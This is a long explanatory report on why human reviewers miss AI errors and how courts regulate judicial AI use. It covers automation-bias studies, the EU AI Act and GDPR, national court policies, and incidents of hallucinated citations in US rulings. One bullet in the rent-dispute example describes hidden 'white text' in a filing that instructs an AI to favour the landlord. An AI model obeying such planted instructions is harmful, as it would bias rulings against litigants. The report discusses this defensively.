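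*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. In one version, the teachers graded a student's exercise with four of five answers marked correct, so the fair grade was 8 out of 10. They first saw a suggested grade of 5, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. When it was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair one on average. When it was attributed to an AI, this gap was 22% larger. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to the AI than to a colleague when the suggestion was too harsh, which would be worrying if it also happens in sentencing or targeting.

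Some professionals do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition, adopting the AI's mistake did harm in only 12 of these. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), more than the 29 in which the AI led them to correct an error.

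### Why reviewers miss errors

How often reviewers catch AI errors depends heavily on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of simple copying mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for which figures count. Lack of expertise also made them reject correct output. In one table, only 21% of the workers accepted an AI figure that was right for a technical reason. In legal work, an invented case is probably more like a copying mistake, because anyone can look it up, while it takes a lawyer to spot that the AI has misread a real case.

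**Time and workload.** According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip independent checks more often under mental strain. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* accepted wrong advice about equally often with and without time pressure, but their resulting estimates were further off when they were rushed. Beck and colleagues found that workers flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for each one. The workers missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

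**Rare errors.** People tend to overlook things they seldom encounter. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A good AI's errors are also rare. If reviewers respond as the students did, the share of errors they catch (d) will fall as the AI improves. The students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn (f) would fall too. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs has a break-even point of about 3.2%. Such a reviewer does less damage to correct outputs but also provides little protection against errors.

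Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three people judge independently and each has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 40%, the majority is right about 35% of the time, less often than one person. Epping and colleagues observed this in practice when majority votes missed more of the rare cells than individuals did.

An AI's explanation can help a reviewer check its reasoning, but people may find a fluent explanation convincing without checking it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. In a study summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the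 effect.

The evidence on listing sources is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which answers with sources were associated with lower overreliance, but the physicians in the dermatology study were easier to mislead when a source seemed supportive. This may be because sources help readers who compare them carefully with the answer but mislead those who only check that they look relevant.

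Once people have seen a suggested answer, they tend to adjust from it instead of starting afresh. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The suggestions for the first ten scans were always right, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and real tools may be wrong less often.

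Feedback may not correct a false belief created by an AI. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI had wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a medicine. Patients recovered equally often without the medicine, but doctors who saw these outcomes still failed to recognise that it was useless.

**Loss of skill.** Reviewers who no longer do the work by hand may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Berger and colleagues describe a paradox in which people keep the final say while becoming less able to use it well. This decline may take years, so short experiments cannot easily measure it. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which people performed better with AI, but were less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. For a court or an intelligence agency, the risk is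 greatest among junior staff who have never learned to do the task without AI.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to try to reduce anchoring is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's output. This is a type of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people before they can accept an output automatically. In one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But three versions of it failed when 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed especially among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

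Other results are also discouraging. The 46 physicians in the dermatology study all answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a customised chatbot before making their own diagnosis did 9.9 points better than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who used it afterwards did 6.8 points better. The difference between the two chatbot groups was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people question an AI's plan for a writing task. "What if" questions produced the highest accuracy, but asking people to examine the plan's assumptions, with or without the "what if" questions, ranked below giving them no prompt.

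Berger and colleagues propose never showing the reviewer the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. They simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements. This method beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

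The new method was more accurate than the usual one when the AI was right. People who see AI advice often ignore it even when it is correct, whereas an independent tiebreaker tends to confirm it. When the AI was wrong, the new method was about 12 points less accurate, but it was still more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital might accept this trade-off, but it is less attractive if the main purpose of review is to stop a rare and disastrous mistake, such as a strike on the wrong building.

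Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating is a useful prompt to look harder, but it doesn't verify the advice, because the models that produce it may share ChatGPT's mistakes. Half the cases contained errors, so the physicians also had far more to catch than they would in ordinary use.

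Practice can counteract the tendency to miss rare errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When half of the images used for feedback showed them, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. An agency could similarly mix known AI errors into its reviewers' training, which would also let it estimate their d and f.

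Bonuses and general training have helped less. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for accuracy, but it had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small and only the top 10% could win it. The workers' attitudes mattered more: those sceptical of AI caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Short training packages for journal peer reviewers produced only modest improvements.

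If none of this works well enough, an organisation can stop asking people to review everything. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions properly with their own judgement, each scan should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check for errors. A rule that a person must approve every ruling or strike prevents this division of labour, even in cases where the person makes the result less accurate.

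## What must a judge do before relying on AI?

Courts almost everywhere agree that a judge must decide each case, whatever an AI has contributed. They disagree about which tasks a judge may give to software, how to check the result, whether to tell the parties, and what happens to a judge who skips the check. The most detailed rules are in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It places most duties on the company that supplies a tool and the court that adopts it, and few on the judge.

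### Which court tools count as high-risk

The Act reserves its most demanding rules for high-risk AI systems, which it defines partly through a list of uses. Point 8(a) of that list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI meant to help courts research a case, interpret its facts and the relevant law, or apply that law. It also covers similar tools for arbitration and other out-of-court procedures if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

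The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this wording to ordinary court software:

| What the tool does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk | Interprets the law and applies it to the facts |
| Suggests precedents after analysing the facts | High-risk | Influences the decision |
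| Recommends whether a case is admissible | High-risk, even if staff review it | Makes a substantive assessment |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | Only prepares the case |
| Proofreads a judge's own draft | Exempt | Improves work that a person has finished |
| Points out facts that a judge's draft doesn't address | Exempt, if it suggests no answers | Improves work that a person has finished |
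| Builds a timeline from the evidence, or searches it | Not high-risk | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribes hearings, anonymises judgments, assigns cases by workload | Not high-risk | Administrative |

The exemptions come from Article 6(3) of the Act and don't apply to systems that profile individuals. A supplier also can't split one product into harmless-looking modules to qualify for them. If a tool extracts the facts, finds similar cases and proposes text for the ruling, the Commission would assess all three functions together.

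Because of these distinctions, the order of work matters. An AI tool is high-risk if it writes a draft for the judge to correct, but exempt if it lists the facts missing from a draft the judge has already written. The exempt arrangement is also better because the judge has to form a view before seeing the AI's output.

The exclusion of transcription tools from the high-risk category is harder to defend, because the Commission accepts that their mistakes could enter the evidence and affect someone's rights. A tool could transcribe a witness's "I did not sign" as "I did sign", and none of the Act's safeguards for high-risk systems would apply.

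A high-risk system remains high-risk even with a human reviewer. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. A drafting tool is therefore high-risk whether the judge rewrites every line or signs without reading, so developers cannot avoid the classification by exaggerating the human role, as they are tempted to do elsewhere.

However, the classification depends on the purpose the supplier gives the system. Perplexity, which the clerk used for the Mississippi order, is a general-purpose tool. If a clerk in Lyon drafted an order with a similar tool, the tool would probably not be high-risk, because its maker did not offer it for judicial work. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a general tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A court that set up a chatbot to draft its judgments might well be changing the tool's purpose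 in this way, but it is much less clear that one clerk using a chatbot on their own initiative would be.

Point 8(a) also leaves out AI used by the parties and their lawyers. A judge can therefore receive a lawyer's filing that cites an invented case and was written with a tool these rules don't cover. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

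### When the Act applies, and where it stops

Courts do not have to comply with the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it for all the uses in Annex III. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

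The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. Tools already on the market get a further grace period. The 2024 text gave suppliers and public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems for public authorities comply.

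The Act does not govern military targeting. Article 2(3) excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The exclusion also covers an intelligence agency's use of AI to attribute a cyberattack. The preamble justifies the exclusion partly by the member states' responsibility for national security, and partly by the view that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if an army lends its software to the police for a criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use.

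### What the supplier must build and the court must do

Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight, and it mainly binds the supplier. In the official text, which the Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

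- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The supplier of a tool that drafts judgments might link each factual statement to a page in the case file, list the areas of law in which the tool performed badly in tests, and let the judge discard a draft with one click. The Act leaves the supplier to choose measures that suit the risks and the setting, and does not prescribe these features.

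Article 14 requires the supplier to make checking possible, but for most systems it does not require anyone to check a particular output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 does not require a similar check before a court relies on an AI-written draft to send someone to prison.

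The duty concerning automation bias is also weak. The supplier has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, which is not the same as reducing it. Training in AI did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on suppliers, because system design and working conditions also cause the bias. A judge with sixty files to finish by Friday may know about automation bias but not have time to guard against it.

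The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*. For a judge's drafting tool, this would normally be the court or the authority that runs it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU's database before they use it. The deployer must tell the people whose cases the system affects that the court is using it.

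The 2026 amendments relaxed the Act's general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not ensure that each person reaches a certain level. Lewis Silkin points out that the stricter requirement in Article 26 remains, so a court still needs competent people to oversee a high-risk tool.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits their purpose, and for at least six months. A court that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before the Mississippi appeal ended. Unless national law sets a longer period, a sensible court would keep them until the case can no longer be appealed.

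Two other articles help the parties. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their plans for human oversight. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI's role in it. Enforcement against courts may be lenient, though, because each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, and regulators may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

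### Can judges do the overseeing?

A court could try to satisfy Article 26 by making each judge responsible for overseeing the tool they use. The judge would review every output and decide whether to follow, disregard or override it. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines this option in light of judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases. Banks concludes that the task is too big for judges alone and proposes a different way of involving them in oversight.

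An individual judge may see too few cases to notice a consistent error. Suppose a tool that proposes compensation for injuries sets its figures for back injuries 10% too low. A judge who handles three such cases a year sees three plausible figures, each within the range that colleagues might award. Someone who compares 500 proposals with the final awards could find the pattern in an afternoon. Judges also don't choose the supplier, read its test results or decide how many cases they receive. They can override a draft, but usually can't withdraw the tool from the court.

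Legal training teaches judges to weigh arguments, notice gaps in reasoning and explain why they disagree, but not how a language model fails. Their independence gives them more authority to reject an output than most employees have, but it may not protect them from *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A judge who thinks a defendant is lying may check a draft less carefully if it supports that view.

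*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that courts should set up dedicated oversight bodies rather than rely solely on individual judges. Such a body could test a tool before judges use it, look for patterns in its errors and withdraw it when necessary. But if a justice ministry controlled the body, the government could influence how judges reason by choosing the software and its settings, so judges would need a major role in running it. The body also could not read every file, so somebody would still have to notice when a draft ignores a witness.

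### When a score counts as the decision

European judges and courts must already comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

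In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to argue that a decision falls outside Article 22 simply because a person signs it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. They could not get a proper explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated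 the score, or from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything.

The same reasoning could apply in court. If family judges received a score predicting whether a parent would pay child maintenance, and ordered deductions from wages whenever the score was low, the score would arguably be the decision, even though a judge signed each order. Whether human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR therefore depends on how much the reviewer contributes, and nominal review is not enough. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a reviewer makes no difference to whether the system is high-risk.

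The comparison has limits because a judge, unlike a bank clerk, usually hears both sides and gives reasons. The Court did not say how often someone must follow a score before they draw on it "strongly", and a high rate of agreement might only mean that the score is good. National law can also authorise automated decisions if it protects the people concerned. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule. Data protection authorities cannot supervise any court acting in its judicial capacity, so a litigant who suspects that a score decided the case would normally have to raise this on appeal.

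SCHUFA is also easier to apply to a score than to a summary, because nobody can measure how often a judge "follows" a ten-page summary. Yet a summary that leaves out one side's best argument may influence the ruling more than a score would, and the judge is less likely to notice.

### What courts' own policies require

Many courts have written their own rules, which apply to judges more directly than the AI Act does. They range from binding orders to non-binding advice, and they vary most in what they forbid.

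Gujarat, a state in western India, has one of the strictest policies. *Gujarat High Court Just Banned AI From the Bench* (Ho, 2026) reports that judges there may not use AI to draft the substance of an order, prepare a judgment, consider bail or a sentence, summarise depositions, or filter evidence for relevance. They may use it for legal research and to improve the language of a draft. Ho, who runs an AI consultancy, calls this the most comprehensive judicial AI ban in the world.

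The courts of Washington, D.C., also forbid users to delegate decisions to AI, but they allow much more in practice. According to Murph's *Guardrails First* (2026), a guide for the courts' support staff permits using AI to predict case outcomes and assess the risk of reoffending. Under the Philippine Supreme Court's framework of February 2026, no AI output may be the *sole* basis for a decision, according to Advocates Philippines' *SC Approves Human-Centered AI Rules; Affirms Human Judgment In Courts*. Read literally, this would let a judge base a decision mainly on an AI output, provided the judge had some other reason as well.

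China's Supreme People's Court said in its 2022 opinions on judicial AI that AI may not replace the judge, however far the technology advances, that its results are only for reference, and that users may stop using it at any time. The same document encourages courts to adopt software that helps with sentencing, generates legal documents and warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. A judge who expects such a warning has a reason to stay close to the usual result, and so may be less free to ignore the software than the rules suggest.

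Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts, sorts AI tools by risk in its Resolution 615 of 2025, much as the EU does. But it treats AI that produces supporting text for judicial decisions as low-risk, as long as the judge supervises the work and finalises the document. The EU treats a similar tool as high-risk. Brazil also bans some systems, including those that predict crime from personality traits and those whose results a person cannot review.

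New York's courts regulate AI tools and their users more than the tasks the tools are used for. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced an interim policy in October 2025. The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025) explains that the policy limits judges and staff to approved generative AI products and requires training. These rules protect confidential information, but a judge can still copy an invented case from an approved product.

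The policies agree most on **verification**. Gujarat's judges must check every citation, statute and legal proposition that an AI supplies against authoritative sources, and may not treat a correctly formatted citation as evidence that the case exists. D.C. makes each user responsible for the accuracy of AI-derived work. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to the federal courts on 31 July 2025. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions and recommends that they independently verify AI output, but leaves individual courts to set their own policies. The Mississippi order was issued eleven days before the guidance, but became a national story when the guidance was already in circulation.

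The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, covers facts as well as law. It requires judges to read the underlying documents even if an AI has told them what the documents contain. This may be the most useful requirement in any of these policies, because checking citations will not reveal that a summary leaves out a witness.

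Courts differ on whether judges must **disclose** their use of AI. Judges in England and Wales do not generally have to describe the research behind a judgment, and they don't have to mention AI either. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, which compares rules from around the world, notes that judges in New Zealand also don't have to disclose their use of generative AI. Colombian judges and staff must state whether they used AI in a decision, which tool they used and how. The Philippine framework requires more detail, including the tool's version and the level of human oversight.

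Colombia's rule followed its Constitutional Court's decision T-323 of 2024. The case concerned a judge who had quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling about a child's medical costs. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached a reasoned decision before consulting the chatbot. It told judges to be transparent about using AI, to verify its answers and never to let it replace human reasoning, and it ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines. The Court could examine the order of events only because the judge had included the questions and answers in the ruling.

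A party who doesn't know that an AI summarised the evidence has no reason to look for the kinds of mistake that AI makes, which is an argument for judges disclosing their use of it. The argument against disclosure is that judges have never had to list which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and that a note about AI may make the losing side distrust a sound ruling. Disclosure seems much more valuable when the tool has interpreted evidence or drafted reasons than when it has only corrected spelling.

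Keeping records of AI use is a compromise. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision it helped them write, but the court's internal system must automatically record that they used it. The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, tells courts to keep an audit of every use of AI and of how a person verified the result. Kerala's rule is more demanding, because a record of use alone does not show how the judge checked the result.

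Few policies attach specific sanctions to a failure to check. Ho reports that in Gujarat, however, a breach counts as misconduct and can lead to disciplinary proceedings, and that nobody can defend an error by blaming the software. Elsewhere, policies mostly restate that judges are responsible for what they sign. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* notes, for example, that the English guidance emphasises judges' personal responsibility for material in their name. Under such policies, litigants depend on ordinary appeals and complaints procedures, which usually begin only after someone outside the court has found the mistake.

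### One rent dispute under three sets of rules

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for six months' unpaid rent at 1,000 a month. The tenant answers that the heating failed for three of those months and that the landlord knew. The file contains the claim, the defence, a witness statement from each side and a bundle of emails. The judge wants an AI to summarise the filings, find the law and draft the order.

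| Step | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | England and Wales | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file | Allowed, subject to data protection law | Not to a public chatbot if it contains private information | Not to a public tool; approved tools only, with limits |
| Summarise the filings | Allowed; probably high-risk if the tool selects the key arguments | Allowed, with care | Barred for depositions and for sorting or evaluating evidence |
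| Find the relevant law | Allowed; high-risk if the tool selects precedents from the facts | Advised against, unless the judge can verify the result | Allowed, if the judge verifies every authority |
| Draft the order | Allowed as a high-risk use | Not banned, but the guidance advises against AI legal analysis | Barred |
| Polish the judge's own draft | Allowed and exempt | Allowed; the judge remains responsible | Allowed |

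England and Gujarat take nearly opposite views on using AI for legal research and summaries. English judges may use it to summarise documents but should be wary of using it for legal research, while judges in Gujarat may use it for research but not to summarise depositions. The English position makes sense if the main danger is invented law, and Gujarat's makes sense if the main danger is that judges stop engaging with the evidence. Anyone can look up a case the AI cites, but a judge has to read the deposition to know what a summary left out.

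Now suppose that the AI's summary has the tenant first complaining in March, after the heating was working again, and that its draft order therefore awards the landlord the full 6,000. In fact, the bundle includes a scanned email from 4 December reporting the fault, which the software could not read. If local law reduces the rent by 20% for each month without heating after the landlord has been told, the right award is 5,400. Comparing the draft with the summary would not reveal the mistake, because both leave out the same email. The judge has to go back to the file, and a careful check would cover:

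- **The input.** Did the tool receive and read every document? The English guidance also warns about "white text", which a party hides in a document so that software can read it but people cannot. A hidden line might instruct the AI to favour the landlord.
- **The facts.** Each name, date and sum in the draft should match the original document.
- **The law.** Each authority must exist, still be in force and support the point for which the draft cites it. A legal database settles whether it exists, but the judge has to read it to know whether it supports the point.
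- **The omissions.** The judge should go through the defence and confirm that the order answers each argument, including the one about the heating.
- **The outcome.** The judge should note a provisional decision, with reasons, before opening the AI's draft.

Only some of these five checks are explicit duties. Gujarat requires the check on the law, and England requires judges to read the documents. The AI Act does not spell out any of the five for judges. Their duty to decide on the evidence comes from national procedure and the right to a fair trial. In a small rent case, doing all five properly could take as long as writing the order, so the judge might be better off writing the order and then asking the AI what is missing from it.

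## What has happened when courts used AI?

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented quotations and other false statements. Each later explained that someone in his office had used an AI tool and that the draft had gone out without review. That summer, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling that relied on two nonexistent cases. The winning side's lawyer had apparently drafted that ruling for the judge.

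### Two drafts that nobody reviewed

The first federal order came from Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Both Neals and the intern's law school prohibited this, but Neals had told his staff about his ban only orally. On 30 June, an early draft of the opinion went onto the public docket before the usual review and citation checks.

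The opinion stood for more than three weeks. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers sent the court a list of errors, which Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley (2025) summarised in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted words that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misreported the outcomes of some cited cases. Neals withdrew it and issued a new one in late August, again declining to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025).

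Henry Wingate's Mississippi order went wrong in a similar way. Besides naming the false plaintiffs and witnesses, it stated without evidence that the new law had led three institutions to cancel diversity programmes. According to Robinson, it also attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July with a corrected version backdated to 20 July. When the state asked him to put the original back on the record, he refused and called the errors "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning.

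The appeals court was much harsher and wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors". At the hearing, one of its judges had asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so AI was not the only reason he lost the case. Arrington reports that Mississippi can now enforce the law again while the lawsuit continues. The teachers and students who had won the injunction lost it partly because of mistakes in the judge's chambers.

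According to the judges, nobody reviewed the drafts, so these cases are little evidence of how well reviewers spot AI errors. The failure was that an unapproved draft could go onto the docket like a finished order. The corrected Mississippi order is better evidence about review. The chambers knew by then that the draft was unreliable, but the corrected order still cited the invented *Cousins* case. The news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned that case the same month.

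Nobody outside the two chambers seems to have checked the explanations. The letters are dated a day apart, answer questions from the same senator and share some sentences almost word for word, including "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Both may be accurate, but the shared wording makes them look less like independent accounts.

Wingate's new printouts of cited cases should catch an invented case, since there would be nothing to print, but catching the false plaintiffs would have required his second reviewer to compare the draft with the case file. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his review process. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts have more to gain by embracing the technology. Staff can also break a ban, as the intern had already done.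 Neither judge's letter mentions a technical lock that would stop staff from publishing a draft before a reviewer releases it.

### When a lawyer drafts the judge's order

Trial judges in the United States often let the lawyers for one side draft an order, which the judge can then edit and sign. This saves time, but if the lawyers used AI to write the draft, the judge may be reviewing AI output without knowing it.

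The Georgia divorce case shows how an invented citation can pass from a lawyer's brief into a ruling. A husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after publishing a notice of the lawsuit instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a proper effort to find her. His lawyer filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The trial court rejected her request in an order that relied on two of them.

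In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the wife pointed out on appeal that the trial court's order cited false cases. The husband's lawyer ignored the point in reply and offered 15 citations, 11 of them invented or irrelevant. One invented case supported a demand that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court noted that the order purports to have been prepared by the same lawyer, but made no finding about who put the false cases in it. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed, and ordered a new hearing.

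The wife nearly lost because she had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. Watkins held that the two fictitious cases rebutted this presumption. If the order had cited real cases that didn't support its conclusion, the presumption would probably have been harder to rebut.

Ten months later, the same thing had happened in a Georgia murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor opposed her request in a brief that cited nonexistent cases, then wrote most of the order denying the request. Land (2026), writing for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, explains that the order also cited nonexistent cases. The justices vacated the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before them for six months, according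 to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). They also told trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that AI may have helped write them, Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports.

These two cases are more troubling than the federal ones. The Georgia orders reached a judge who had the authority to reject them and could have looked up the citations in minutes. Requiring judges to disclose their own use of AI would not have helped either, because they may not have known that AI was involved. The simplest protection would be to require whoever drafts an order to attach the authorities it cites.

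### How many invented citations have courts found?

Most of the known errors come from people who file documents in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions about AI hallucinations in legal cases. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

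The database counts decisions rather than filings, and Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The total therefore omits false citations that everyone overlooked and those that a judge noticed but ignored. It also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI.

Vaquill, a legal data company, broke down the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. About 20 entries named neither, and these include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. An entry that names both a lawyer and a judge would be counted under lawyers, so the exact number of judges is unclear, but it is tiny by comparison.

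Judges may make fewer of these errors because they have clerks and citation checkers, but their errors are also less likely to come to light. A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent who wants to discredit it and then to a judge, whereas often only the losing side has a reason to check a judge's ruling, and it may not be able to afford an appeal. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges said they had used AI in their judicial work. Thirty percent said they used it for legal research, and about 40% said others in their chambers did. The judges who answered may have been unusually interested in AI, but the few judicial errors on record are probably not the only ones.

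New hallucination cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI and does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. The fall is encouraging, although decisions lag behind the filings they discuss. Lawyers who use specialist software can still file hallucinated material. Of the 117 entries for American lawyers that name a tool, Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

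Lawyers and judges also face different consequences. Among lawyer entries that record a payment, the median is $3,000. Courts have also struck out briefs and referred lawyers for discipline. In the Mississippi and Georgia cases, the appeals courts threw out the judges' orders but did not penalise the judges.

### Do risk scores improve bail and sentencing?

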